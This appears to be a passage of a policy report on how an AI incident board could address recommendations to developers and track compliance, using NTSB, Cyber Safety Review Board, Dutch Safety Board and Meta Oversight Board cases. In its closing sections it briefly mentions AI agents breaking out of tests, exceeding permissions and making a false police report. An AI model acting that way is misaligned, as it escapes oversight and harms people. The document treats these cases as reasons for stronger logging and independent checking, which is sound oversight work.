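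Plummer wanted companies to report serious incidents "to any relevant federal regulators", without specifying which ones. For a while, Congress itself may fill that role. Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the breach in September, and LaCasse reports that House Democrats have discussed a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won the chamber, which they did in November. Such a committee could make a developer's chief executive explain in public why the company had ignored a recommendation, but it could not order the company to follow the recommendation.

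## Addressing recommendations directly to technology companies

An AI board could also send recommendations directly to the company rather than to the authorities. A developer can change how it tests its models without anyone's permission, but it is also free to refuse. A US government board for cyber incidents, the Dutch accident board and a board that Meta set up to review its content decisions have all sent recommendations to technology companies, which were free to refuse them.

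### The Cyber Safety Review Board and Microsoft

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB, in May 2021. It began work in 2022 under the Department of Homeland Security. It had no statute of its own, no full-time investigators and no power to subpoena documents, and companies had no duty to respond to it. *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a hearing on these weaknesses held by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, told the senators that an NTSB built the same way would leave crash investigations to the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive.

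The board's best-known report came out three months later. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into the Microsoft email accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary. They used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but had not. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open government ones. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, and only because it paid for a premium license that included a log of who had opened each mailbox.

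The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Two of its 25 recommendations, addressed to Microsoft alone, were to publish a dated plan for company-wide security reforms and to consider pausing new features until security had improved. Two more named Microsoft alongside other cloud providers, and 12 addressed cloud providers in general, in some cases together with government agencies or standards bodies. The other nine were for federal bodies, standards bodies and large enterprises.

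Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report and was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it. The NTSB rarely gets such complete agreement from a regulator. Microsoft had already tied part of its top executives' pay to security progress. In September it reported that it had moved its signing keys into dedicated secure hardware that replaces them automatically, a change that would have stopped a 2016 key from working in 2023. But by its own count in April 2025, only five of its 28 security objectives were close to completion.

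Almost all the evidence that Microsoft acted comes from Microsoft itself. The board foresaw this problem and asked the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to check every year which of the recommended practices each major provider had adopted, and to publish the results, including any refusal to answer. CISA does not appear to have published any results. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, praised Microsoft's "significant effort" to improve its basic security. Joyce represented the National Security Agency on the board, so his opinion carries some weight, but he was writing within days of the report's release and must have been describing work that Microsoft began before it.

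In July 2025 hackers, some linked to the Chinese state, broke into organizations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft's first patches had not fully fixed these flaws. The attack suggests that progress reports are a poor measure of whether the hazard has fallen. It isn't evidence of whether Microsoft carried out the board's recommendations, because it hit servers that customers run themselves, not Microsoft's cloud.

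### The government as a customer

Microsoft was under pressure from Congress, which had called Smith to explain the failures in public. The federal government was also a large customer. Eight of the 12 board members who took part in the review were federal officials, some from agencies that help set security terms for cloud services. None of the four private members worked for a rival cloud provider.

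The government got one important change before the board's review was announced in August 2023. In July, about a week after disclosing the intrusion, Microsoft agreed with CISA to give customers more security logs at no extra charge. When the board later recommended that providers stop charging extra for such logs, it acknowledged that Microsoft had recently changed its practice.

In other recommendations, the board tried to use federal purchasing to put lasting pressure on companies, which can ignore an advisory board but must meet a buyer's conditions to make a sale. It asked FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, to re-examine older approvals, require providers to supply access logs for free, and hold special reviews in especially serious cases. The results of a special review would help decide whether a service kept its approval.

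Purchasing conditions can also cover more than the product being sold. The board suggested that federal contracts require cloud providers to report suspected attacks by foreign states on the providers' own corporate systems. An AI board would need contracts of this kind, because the Hugging Face incident began in one of OpenAI's internal tests, and a contract covering only the finished chatbot would not apply to those.

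This method only works if the buyer can stop using the company's products. An agency that runs its email, documents and logins on Microsoft products cannot easily drop them after a critical report. Switching between AI models is probably easier for now, since several developers sell comparable ones, but it will become harder as agencies build their procedures around a particular system.

In January 2025, less than ten months after the Microsoft report, the new administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including this board. That left nobody on the board to ask Microsoft for proof, and the board never finished its investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. A bill from November 2026 would create a new review board for cyber and AI incidents.

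### The Dutch Safety Board and software makers

The Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid) has its own statute, which makes it harder to abolish. It chooses most of its cases and can investigate in almost any sector. The statute covers events that cause, or could have caused, death, injury, or damage to the environment or to a "thing". Dutch courts count information as a thing, so a software flaw can qualify. Dutch law also requires recipients of the board's recommendations to respond, within six months for government bodies and a year for others.

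The board used this broad mandate after Citrix, an American software company, disclosed a serious flaw on December 17, 2019, in software that employees use to log in from outside the office. 80% of Dutch central government organizations used the software. Citrix had no patch ready, so it published a temporary workaround, which attackers could use to work out the flaw. The National Cyber Security Centre received information about vulnerable organizations across the country but warned only central government and providers of vital services, because it read its legal mandate narrowly. At least 25 Dutch servers were still compromised in July 2020.

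The Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid's *Kwetsbaar door software* (2021) ("Vulnerable through software") made seven recommendations. In two of them, it asked software makers collectively to develop good security practices and commit to them in customer contracts, and to warn and help all their customers when a flaw appeared. In the others, it asked the Dutch government to warn every potential victim, help buyers set joint security requirements and tighten its own rules on digital security. It also asked the European Commission for a law making software makers responsible and liable.

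For practical reasons, the board sent the recommendations for software makers to the companies and open-source projects involved in the incidents it had studied, and to BSA, an industry association. BSA (2022) replied that it "takes note" of them. It argued that software without defects is not a realistic standard, that customers often control the conditions security depends on, and that the industry already had a well-developed system for disclosing flaws. It recommended its own guide to secure software but did not promise that its members would put anything in their contracts. It also could not have committed Citrix, which was not a member.

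BSA was right that flaws are unavoidable, as the board itself had already said. The board had asked for better practices and faster warnings, not perfect code. A recommendation to an entire industry makes this sort of answer easy, because an association can reply for companies that have made no commitments.

Dutch bodies also responded, though not always with a decision. The employers' federations VNO-NCW and MKB-Nederland sent their *Reactie OvV onderzoek Citrix* (2022) on June 10. Five days later, just before the six-month deadline, the responsible minister asked for more time in the *Brief inzake het verzoek tot uitstel van de reactie op het rapport* (2022). The government's cybersecurity strategy followed in October. That December, a change in the law let the National Cyber Security Centre share threat information more widely, which went at least some way toward providing the warnings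 the board had wanted.

The largest change came from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024 and sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Most of its obligations apply from December 2027, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The table compares the act with what the Dutch board had requested.

| Request | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|
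| Makers responsible for security | Yes, from design through a support period that is normally at least five years |
| Reporting of vulnerabilities | Yes, for flaws that attackers are exploiting, since September 2026 |
| Traceable components | Yes, though makers need not publish the list |
| Recalls | Yes, authorities can order them |
| Independent audits | Partly; most makers may assess their own products |
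| Sharing lessons from attacks | Partly, mainly through reports on trends |
| Compulsory "bug bounties", which reward outsiders for finding flaws | No, though makers need a policy for handling outside reports |
| Liability for the consequences | No; a separate directive covers some harm to individuals |

The act closely resembles what the board recommended, but there is little sign that the board's report changed what the EU did, though it may have added to the political pressure. The Commission had announced the act in September 2021, three months before the report. The board knew this and referred in its recommendation to the commissioners' existing initiatives. The act also leaves out the board's two most distinctive requests, compulsory bug bounties and liability within the same law.

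The hazard remained in the meantime. In July 2025 the Dutch prosecution service had to disconnect most of its systems after hackers exploited another Citrix flaw. According to DutchNews.nl (2025), the justice ministry said the service had installed the recommended patches, but they had not fully removed the problem. The following month, according to Techzine's *Citrix vulnerability affects several critical Dutch organizations*, the cybersecurity center reported that attackers had compromised several critical organizations through Citrix products. The new EU obligations did not yet apply, so these attacks are not evidence of whether the act works, but they show how much risk remained after three and a half years in which software makers could largely decide for themselves what to do.

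### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has made hundreds of recommendations to one company, so it offers the best data on how the relationship between a recommending body and a company develops. Meta created the board to review decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and pays for it through a trust. The board's rulings on individual cases bind Meta unless complying would break the law, but its policy recommendations are not binding (Oversight Board, 2024). Meta has promised to answer every recommendation publicly, normally within 60 days, though this promise is not a legal duty.

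By the end of 2025, Meta had answered 326 recommendations, according to the *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Counts of how many it has carried out vary by source.

| Source | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 80% of 326 | Recommendations it has committed to implement or to explore |
| Oversight Board | 60% of more than 250 | Recommendations implemented or in progress |
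| MediaPost | About 75% of more than 300 | Recommendations described as implemented |

The first figure comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, the second from an undated counter on the board's website, and the third from MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Meta's figure is the least informative because a company can explore an idea and then reject it.

Meta's progress report allows a better estimate. Its appendix for the second half of 2025 covers 89 recommendations, of which Meta marked 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and two as needing no further updates. If the 66 marked as in progress or long term all belong to the 80%, Meta had finished about 195 of the 326, or 60%. Reaching 75% would probably require counting many recommendations that Meta says it was already following.

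Even "complete" does not mean that Meta did what the board asked. The board often publishes a test of whether Meta has implemented a recommendation. Of the eight transparency recommendations that Meta marked complete in that half-year, four came with such a test, and Meta's explanations do not show that it met any of the four tests.

Two of the four recommendations concerned the Meta Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to follow what was spreading on Facebook. The board wanted proof that Meta had given at least 75% of CrowdTangle's former users access to the new library within three weeks. Meta declined to share a list of those users, citing privacy, and pointed to its new application portal. The board also wanted a survey showing that at least 75% of the library's users could reasonably continue their research. Meta described improvements to the tool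 and closed the recommendation without mentioning a survey.

The Oversight Board keeps its own records of how Meta responds to its recommendations. *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* separates those the public can confirm were implemented from those that Meta only reports having implemented or describes as work it already does. The board also judges the quality of Meta's answer separately from the result. In 2021 it asked Meta to publish a list of the organizations and people the company had designated as dangerous. Meta refused, and an older table by the board records the answer as comprehensive and the recommendation as declined. An AI board could usefully make the same distinction, because a developer may give a full and honest explanation for doing nothing.

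Some changes are easier to verify. Turner reports that, after guidance from the Oversight Board, Meta began telling more users when it had removed their posts because of a government complaint under local law. Over a year, the notification rate rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. Based on published information, the board says Meta is fully or partly carrying out a growing share of its recommendations (Oversight Board, 2026).

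The board's future is less certain. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's budget significantly in 2026, was referring fewer cases and might stop paying after 2028. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, co-chair Carozza announced that Meta had committed enough money to keep the board operating through 2028. The two accounts are compatible, since the board has funding for about two years and Meta, the company it criticizes, will have a large say in what happens after that.

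So far this has not silenced the Oversight Board (2026), which issued a public statement in October about Meta's handling of an Instagram account and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere. But Meta can bypass the board. In January 2025 the company announced that it would end its US fact-checking program and loosen its rules on speech, and the board later complained that Meta had acted hastily and outside its regular procedure.

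### When companies comply

Companies adopt inexpensive recommendations more readily, as recipients of NTSB recommendations seem to, but the risk of embarrassment also matters. Surveying researchers would cost Meta almost nothing, yet the results might embarrass it. A developer might likewise spend millions on monitoring its agents and still refuse to publish how often the monitoring fails.

Companies are also more likely to adopt recommendations if they are already working on a fix. Microsoft announced its main security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, five months before the board's report. Much of what it later presented as its response to the report expanded that program.

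A large customer can make it expensive for a technology company to refuse a recommendation, as the change to Microsoft's logs suggests. Small customers cannot do this alone, so the Dutch Safety Board's *Fundamental intervention is needed to ensure Dutch digital safety and security* advised government and business to join forces as buyers. The full report mentions that some Dutch banks were already doing so.

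The body that makes a recommendation also needs to keep following up on it. In its 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, the Oversight Board asked Meta for data about account restrictions, and Meta was still reporting on that request in the second half of 2025. Meta could have let the request drop, as Tesla did for years with recommendations from the NTSB, but it had promised to keep reporting to the board, and the board still existed to read its reports. The Cyber Safety Review Board can no longer follow up with Microsoft on its recommendations.

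Much of the evidence supports the objection that companies only adopt what they had already planned. Microsoft changed its logging before the Cyber Safety Review Board took up the case. Meta closed the Oversight Board's request for data on account restrictions largely by pointing to reports that EU law requires it to publish, so the law did more than the recommendation in that case. Those reports give figures only for EU countries, while the Oversight Board had asked for a breakdown by region and country.

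But the objection goes too far. Microsoft published a blog post with a theory of how the hackers stole its key, and soon found that it had no evidence for the central claim. It told the board that the errors were "not material" and left the post uncorrected for six months. It added a correction in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it in writing and just as the board was finishing its review. It is hard to believe that Microsoft would have corrected the post when it did without the board.

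Meta's ban on the Arabic word "shaheed" is a more mixed case. Meta had removed posts that used the word, often translated as "martyr", for people on its list of dangerous individuals. Meta effectively ended the blanket ban after the board advised it to. It had asked for that advice, so it was presumably open to a change, but the board seems to have influenced which change it made.

An investigation can influence a company's plans before the report is published. Microsoft announced its security program before the report but after the review had begun, so the prospect of criticism may have contributed to it. An AI board could get better evidence of its own influence by asking a developer in writing, at the start of an investigation, which changes the developer has already approved and when they will take effect. The board could then judge its influence by what the developer does beyond that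 list.

### Choosing the recipient

An AI board will often have to choose between addressing one developer, all developers or a buyer. It could decide as follows.

1. **Find out who made the decision that went wrong.** If it was a choice within one company, such as who may halt a test, the board should write to that company's chief executive and ask for a specific change by a specific date.

2. **Check the other developers.** The Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed Microsoft's main competitors and found that they had controls that Microsoft lacked. This showed that the failure was partly Microsoft's own, and that the controls were feasible. If other developers have the same weakness, the board should send the recommendation to each of them by name. Writing only to an association invites a reply like BSA's.

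3. **Ask what a developer would lose by complying.** If the measure is cheap and does not delay a product, a direct request may be enough. If it would slow one developer while its competitors carried on, the board should expect refusals or vague promises and look for a buyer who can insist on it.

4. **Test the buyer's leverage.** The buyer needs to spend enough for the developer to care, have another supplier it could realistically use, and be able to write a contract that covers the hazard. If any of these is missing, a recommendation to the buyer will probably achieve little, and the board will need one of the authorities with legal power over developers.

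5. **Give someone else the job of checking.** Whenever the board asks a developer to act, it should ask a buyer or a public agency to verify the result and publish what it finds. The recipient of this second request needs the staff and the political support to do it, which CISA may have lacked.

Suppose the board found that OpenAI's staff had overlooked warnings during a test because nobody had clear authority to stop it. The board would ask OpenAI to name the people who have that authority and to rehearse a shutdown. If interviews showed that other developers had equally vague rules, the board would write to each of them too. Both steps would require little of the companies, so it would be reasonable to ask them directly. If the board also wanted developers to delay a release until an outside expert had watched such a rehearsal, it would do better to ask the federal government to make this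 a condition of its AI contracts.

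## Writing recommendations that can be checked, and tracking them

Whoever receives a recommendation, the board will eventually have to decide whether they have carried it out. That decision is much easier if the board defined what would count as carrying it out before sending the recommendation.

The NTSB did this well after a de Havilland DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, in September 2022, killing all ten people aboard. A part that controls the plane's pitch was missing a lock ring, so a nut unscrewed in flight and the plane dived into the water. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page describes how the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, responded to three recommendations. The company changed the maintenance manual to require a new lock ring whenever mechanics repair or dismantle the part, and added clearer instructions for assembly and inspection. It also warned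 all operators about unapproved moisture seals that made the part harder to assemble correctly. The NTSB closed all three recommendations in April 2026.

Anyone with a copy of the manual can confirm that it changed. The warning is a weaker result because De Havilland only had to send a message, and no one but the operators knows whether they removed the seals.

### Seven steps

An AI board would have less power behind it than the NTSB, so it would need to be stricter about what it asks for and how it judges the result. It could handle each recommendation as follows.

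1. Ask for one action. If a recommendation asks a developer to keep better records and train its staff, and the developer does only one of these, neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable" is a fair verdict.
2. Name the recipients and judge each one separately. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, describes two recommendations on briefing and training air traffic controllers that went to the FAA and three contractors. The contractors satisfied the board and the FAA did not.
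3. Write down the test of completion, including what evidence the board will accept and who will examine it.
4. Set a deadline. An accident board may lack the authority to impose one, as Roggow notes, but it can announce the date after which it will treat inaction as refusal.
5. Publish the recipient's answer in full.
6. Publish the board's judgment beside the answer, with reasons.
7. Say in advance what will close the recommendation and who decides. Under the NTSB's *status definitions*, only a vote of the board can do so, which stops staff from quietly dropping an awkward case.

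A 2021 NTSB recommendation shows the value of publishing a recipient's reply together with the investigator's assessment of it. The NTSB asked the FAA to tell its inspectors about a particular accident and to stress the existing guidance on overseeing operators in upheaval, such as a merger or bankruptcy. The FAA replied that it had described the accident in a daily broadcast to employees and considered the matter finished. The NTSB pointed out that the broadcast had gone out before the recommendation and had not stressed the guidance. A reader who saw only the FAA's letter would probably have believed that the FAA had done what was asked.

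### The status codes

The NTSB records its judgments as status codes. The table paraphrases the definitions in the NTSB's *Status Explanation*. It also shows how each code has counted in the board's acceptance rate, which is the share of judged recommendations that the NTSB regards as accepted.

| Status | Meaning | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open, await response | The recipient has not answered yet | Left out |
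| Open, response received | The board members have not yet approved a judgment of the answer | Left out |
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans to do what the board asked | Accepted |
| Open, acceptable alternate response | The recipient plans something else that would meet the aim | Accepted |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees, offers too little or is too slow, and the board wants it to reconsider | Not accepted |
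| Closed, exceeds recommended action | The recipient did more than the board had in mind | Accepted |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient did what the board asked | Accepted |
| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient met the aim in another way | Accepted |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient refuses and the board sees no point in arguing further | Not accepted |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient convinced the board that the request was mistaken, unnecessary or misdirected | Left out |
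| Closed, no longer applicable | Events have removed the reason for the request | Left out |
| Closed, superseded | A newer recommendation replaces this one | Left out |

A separate code covers recipients that never answer. Some codes also combine "superseded" with an assessment of what the recipient had done by then.

Each of the NTSB's three definitions of a successful closure begins with the recipient indicating that it has finished. In transport, the NTSB can often check this by reading a document. For example, the Coast Guard asked it to close a 2012 recommendation on testing civilian staff for alcohol and drugs after accidents, because the Coast Guard had updated its policies. The NTSB read the new policies, found that they allowed drug tests only for civilians who direct ship traffic, and closed the recommendation as unacceptable. An AI developer's internal systems are much harder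 to inspect than a published policy.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, uses similar codes but has two stricter rules. It rates a plan as acceptable only if the recipient supplies a written timetable, and it counts 270 days of silence as an unacceptable response. An AI board should copy both rules, with a much shorter limit on silence.

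### What the acceptance rate counts

The NTSB's acceptance rate has been calculated like this:

acceptance rate = (closed acceptable + open acceptable) ÷ (closed acceptable + open acceptable + closed unacceptable + open unacceptable)

The board's figures for the FAA are detailed but old, dating from the start of 2009. By then the board had closed 3,090 recommendations because the FAA had exceeded them (9), done what the board asked (2,556) or done something as good (525). Another 264 were open with acceptable answers, with the FAA promising the recommended action on 236 and an alternative on 28. The board had closed 659 others as unacceptable, and 94 were open with unacceptable answers.

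The accepted total is therefore 3,090 + 264 = 3,354, which is 81.67% of the total judged, 3,354 + 659 + 94 = 4,107. But the board had issued 4,429 recommendations to the FAA and closed only 3,090 of them, or 69.8%, as acceptable. The rest included 148 that the board had reconsidered and 81 still waiting for an answer, so not all of them were failures.

Counting promises as acceptance did not inflate the FAA's acceptance rate. Excluding all open recommendations would have raised the rate slightly, to 82.4%, because the open refusals would have dropped out too. The table shows a much larger effect for a recipient with a short record.

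| Recommendations | Acceptance rate | Closed as acceptable, as a share of all issued |
|---|---|---|
| To the FAA, up to early 2009 | 81.7% | 69.8% |
| To NHTSA, up to early 2009 | 89.1% | 62.4% |
| To the pipeline regulator, up to early 2009 | 92.1% | 29.3% |
| Aviation, all recipients, issued 2015–2019, as of January 2025 | 75.8% | 42.8% |

The pipeline regulator had existed in its current form only since 2005 and had inherited 25 open recommendations. Of the 35 recommendations counted as accepted, 23 were promises it had not yet fulfilled. An AI board would start in the same position, with a record of almost nothing but promises, so its first acceptance rates would mean very little.

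The last row uses Roggow's data on 187 aviation recommendations. At least five years after the NTSB issued them, recipients had completed 80, and another 55 were still open with answers the board considered acceptable. Some of those 55 may need a long time, since a new aviation rule can take years. But under this formula, a recipient can get credit for a promise for as long as the board accepts its plan.

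### Why the rate hardly moves

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives an overall acceptance rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. The rate is steady mostly because each figure appears to cover everything since 1967, not one year's results. Suppose the board has judged 10,000 recommendations and recipients have accepted 82% of them. If it judges 200 more the next year and recipients refuse half, the cumulative rate falls only to 81.4%.

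In *Up in the Air*, an investigation by the television unit InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism at Indiana University, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues analyzed the 1,396 recommendations that the NTSB had made to the FAA since 2000. They found that nearly 25% had been closed as unacceptable or replaced with new recommendations after later crashes. In the 2009 figures for the FAA, which go back to 1967, unacceptable and superseded closures made up only 16% of all recommendations issued.

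This suggests that the FAA has become less willing to do what the board asks, though the comparison is rough because the two periods overlap and the board sometimes replaces a recommendation for good reasons. Still, a fall of this kind would barely show in a cumulative rate.

Railroads may offer a starker example. The Federal Railroad Administration's cumulative acceptance rate was 75.6% in early 2009. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), published by the trade site Trains.com in January 2026, reported a journalism center's finding that the agency had acted on five of 81 NTSB recommendations. The figures cover different sets of recommendations, so they do not measure a decline, but it would be hard to guess from the acceptance rate that the agency had acted on so few.

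An AI board could avoid the problem by grouping recommendations by the year it issued them. For each year, it would publish how many recipients had completed, promised or refused the action, how many had not answered, and how many recommendations the board had withdrawn or replaced. Readers could then see whether recipients had done by 2028 what they promised in 2027.

### Counting the same year twice

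The NTSB issued 131 recommendations in 2025, or 302 if each is counted once for every recipient. Its annual report gives both totals. After a gas explosion at a candy factory in West Reading, Pennsylvania, for example, the board addressed recommendations to all 50 states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia. A recommendation sent to all of them adds 1 to the first total and 52 to the second.

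The NTSB's two sets of closure figures for the same year do not match. The annual report lists 113 acceptable and 12 unacceptable closures, while the board's *Safety Recommendations* page, updated in August 2026, lists 67 and 9. Both sources state that they count closures by recipient. The most likely explanation is that the web page counts each recommendation once, despite its note. That would fit the urgent closures, which number 16 in the report and 3 on the page, since the board can close one urgent request many times if it went to many recipients. The NTSB does not explain the gap, so this is a guess. The gap makes little difference to the success rate, which is 90% on the report's figures and 88% on the page's.

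The board has also applied its best-known figure, an 82% success rate, to two different totals. In the annual report, the rate covers only the about 13,000 closed recommendations. The NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) applies it to all 15,682 issued, which would mean roughly 2,200 more successes. The larger total is probably a slip, because 1,143 recommendations were still open at the time.

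Limiting each recommendation to one action can make the acceptance rate misleading. Suppose a board wants six changes from a developer, five of them trivial, and the developer makes only those five. The board would report an acceptance rate of 83% if it had made six recommendations, but a refusal if it had put all six changes in one. Separate recommendations are still better because they show which changes the developer refused. But the board should mark the most important ones before the developer responds, and report on those separately.

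The same temptation affects what a board asks for. A board that wants a high acceptance rate can request bulletins, reminders and reviews, which are easy for recipients to carry out. The NTSB has often resisted this. Since 2016 it has asked the FAA to require flight data recorders on all charter and commuter aircraft, and it has repeated the request five times. The later accidents that prompted those repeats killed at least 19 people, according to Featherston and colleagues. The request remains open, with the FAA's response rated unacceptable. This lowers the board's acceptance rate every year, but dropping the request to improve the figures would be worse.

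### Closing too early, or too quietly

A board can also close a recommendation before the recipient has finished. The inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) audits the CSB as well. The office's *U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Should Improve Its Recommendations Process* (2012) found that 218 of the 588 recommendations the CSB had issued were still open in December 2010, and that the CSB did not consistently meet its own goals for getting them carried out on time.

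The auditors then had to track their own recommendations to the CSB. In a follow-up letter, the EPA Office of Inspector General (2013) sensibly treated two of them as unresolved because the CSB had agreed to them without giving dates or plans. But it closed two others because the CSB had begun the work and supplied plans. If the CSB had then stopped halfway, the auditors' records would still have listed both as closed.

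The letter also records that the inspector general wanted a limit on how long the CSB's members could postpone a vote, and that the CSB refused. An AI board should accept such a limit, because only a vote can change a recommendation's status, and until the vote is held the public sees the old one. Even a well-run board can be slow to update a status. In 2018 the NTSB urgently asked the FAA to ban open-door passenger flights with harnesses that people could not quickly release. The FAA did so within three days, but the recommendation stayed open for 129 days.

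Replacing an old recommendation can hide a failure as well. The NTSB (2019) closed a railroad recommendation from 2004 because a new one had superseded it. The problem was 15 years old, but the open recommendation dated from 2019. The formula also leaves recommendations marked only "superseded" out of the acceptance rate. The board handled this better in its report on the 2009 Colgan Air crash, which marked two recommendations from 2003 as both unacceptable and superseded. When an AI board replaces a recommendation, it should always record whether the response to the old one was acceptable and keep the original date with the new one.

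### One recommendation, written badly and well

Suppose an AI board investigates an incident in which an agent broke out of a test, and finds that the developer had already deleted some of the records. A hurried draft might read:

> AI developers should improve their logging of agent activity so that relevant information is available after an incident.

Almost any change would count as an improvement, and the developer would decide what was relevant. Nobody in particular has to answer, and there is no date. A better version would be:

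> To the chief executive of the developer: From June 1, 2027, keep a complete record of every internal test in which an AI agent can use tools. Store each record for at least 12 months somewhere that neither the agent nor the staff running the test can change or delete it.

The board would define a complete record as the agent's instructions and written reasoning, every command and its result, every outside connection, and every alert with the name of whoever handled it. It would limit the request to internal tests because records of customers' conversations raise privacy questions that need a separate recommendation.

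The board should also explain why records should be kept for 12 months. Anthropic did not notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police for well over a month, so a developer that deleted its records after 30 days would have had no records of the incident left to examine.

An estimate of the storage cost would help too. Featherston and colleagues found the word "cost" in the correspondence on 90 recommendations to the FAA that had unacceptable responses. According to its status definitions, the NTSB does no formal cost-benefit studies, so the only figures may come from the recipient.

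To check completion, an outside examiner would pick 60 tests at random from the previous three months and look for a complete record of each. If 5% of all tests lacked one, the chance of the sample including none of them would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so a clean sample would be good evidence that gaps were rare. The examiner must draw the sample from an independent list, such as the developer's records of computing jobs, because a test that nobody logged would not appear in the logging system. The examiner would also try to delete a record from an ordinary staff account.

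The table shows how the vague version moves through the codes under the NTSB's usual practice and how the precise version moves through them under the stricter rules.

| What happens | Vague version | Precise version |
|---|---|---|
| The developer agrees that logging is important | Open, acceptable | Open, unacceptable, because there is no timetable |
| It sends a plan with dates | Open, acceptable | Open, acceptable |
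| It announces that the work is finished | Closed, acceptable | Open, acceptable, until the examiner has checked |
| The examiner finds no record for 4 of the 60 tests, all run by a contractor | Nobody looks | Open, unacceptable |
| The developer includes the contractor's tests and a new sample is complete | Nobody looks | Closed, acceptable |

If the developer kept records for nine months and showed that it always detected incidents within three months, the board could accept that as an alternative. If it proved that storing one type of data would expose dangerous information, the board could reconsider that part and issue a narrower request. If it refused, the board would argue for a while and then close the recommendation as unacceptable.

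The vague version counts as a success from the developer's first letter, while the precise version counts as a failure twice before it counts as a success. A board that writes good recommendations should expect a lower acceptance rate for a while and warn its funders in advance.

### When the model is replaced within months

The NTSB usually monitors a recommendation for several years. A third of the closed recommendations in Roggow's data took almost five years or longer. An AI developer might retire the model involved in an incident before answering the board.

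The logging recommendation would still apply after a model is retired because it covers a practice rather than a particular model. If the board instead recommended that a developer "retrain model X so that it stops when a task is impossible", the developer could retire the model and ask the board to close the recommendation as no longer applicable, even if the next model had the same fault. The board should agree only if the developer shows that the replacement does not have the fault. Until then, the recommendation should automatically apply to the replacement.

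Deadlines would also have to change. For a fault in a model's behavior, the board could ask for action by a fixed date or before the developer starts testing the next model with tools, whichever comes first. The developer should keep a copy of the old model and the test setup so that an examiner can reproduce the original failure and run the same test on the next model.

Successful closures should also expire. A lock ring that fits today will still fit next year if mechanics follow the manual, but a developer may rebuild its test system several times in that period. The NTSB has no code for a fix that has lapsed. An AI board could add the code "closed, verified until [date]" and repeat the check with each major model. This would burden both the board and the developer, so it makes sense only for the most important recommendations.

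### Who could check a fix inside a developer

The developer's own staff could check fastest, and their check may be enough for minor recommendations. The board should label such results "reported complete, not verified", much as Meta's Oversight Board separates what the public can confirm from what Meta reports.

For serious faults, the examiner has to come from outside the developer and work on better terms than METR and Redwood Research accepted at OpenAI. Those terms ruled out judging the company's safeguards, and the records in the logging recommendation are a safeguard. The AI board should therefore write the examiner's instructions, even if the developer pays. The examiner could give the board the sensitive details in confidence and publish only the sample size, the number of failures and the verdict.

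Developers would find it harder to turn away public authorities. The EU's AI Office could check a fix while evaluating a model, and California's independent verification organizations could do so once they exist. An assessor appointed under an FTC settlement could check fixes at the company that settled. Until one of these is available, an AI board would need the developer's consent to check a fix, and it should publicly record any refusal as an unacceptable response.

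The board should keep checking for compliance after it closes a recommendation. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Should Track Adherence* (2007) found that recipients had continued to adhere to closed recommendations, but that the CSB did not follow up to confirm this. Chemical plants change slowly, so the CSB may have lost little by not following up. But an AI developer can switch off its record-keeping in an afternoon, perhaps to save money or speed up a test, and the board might not learn of it until the next incident.

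Even perfect records would show only that the developer had acted, not that the risk of an agent breaking out had fallen. To measure that risk, the board could ask developers to report how often agents exceed their permissions and how long staff take to notice. Better records would probably increase the number of reported incidents initially, because developers would detect ones they used to miss, so the board should watch detection time first.

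## Naming recipients in public

Publishing a recipient's answer takes a board almost no effort, but it achieves little unless some readers can penalize a refusal. Customers can buy from a competitor, and investors can sell their shares if they expect lawsuits or new rules. Employees can protest or leave. Legislators can require by law what the recipient refused to do. Other firms may quietly fix the same fault because they do not want to be named next.

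OpenAI responded quickly to publicity in May 2024. The news site Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Within days, OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not hold them to the promise. The change was easy to make, and the policy had offended the kind of researchers OpenAI needed to recruit and keep. An AI board's recommendations will usually be harder to adopt.

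### Sixty-eight bridges

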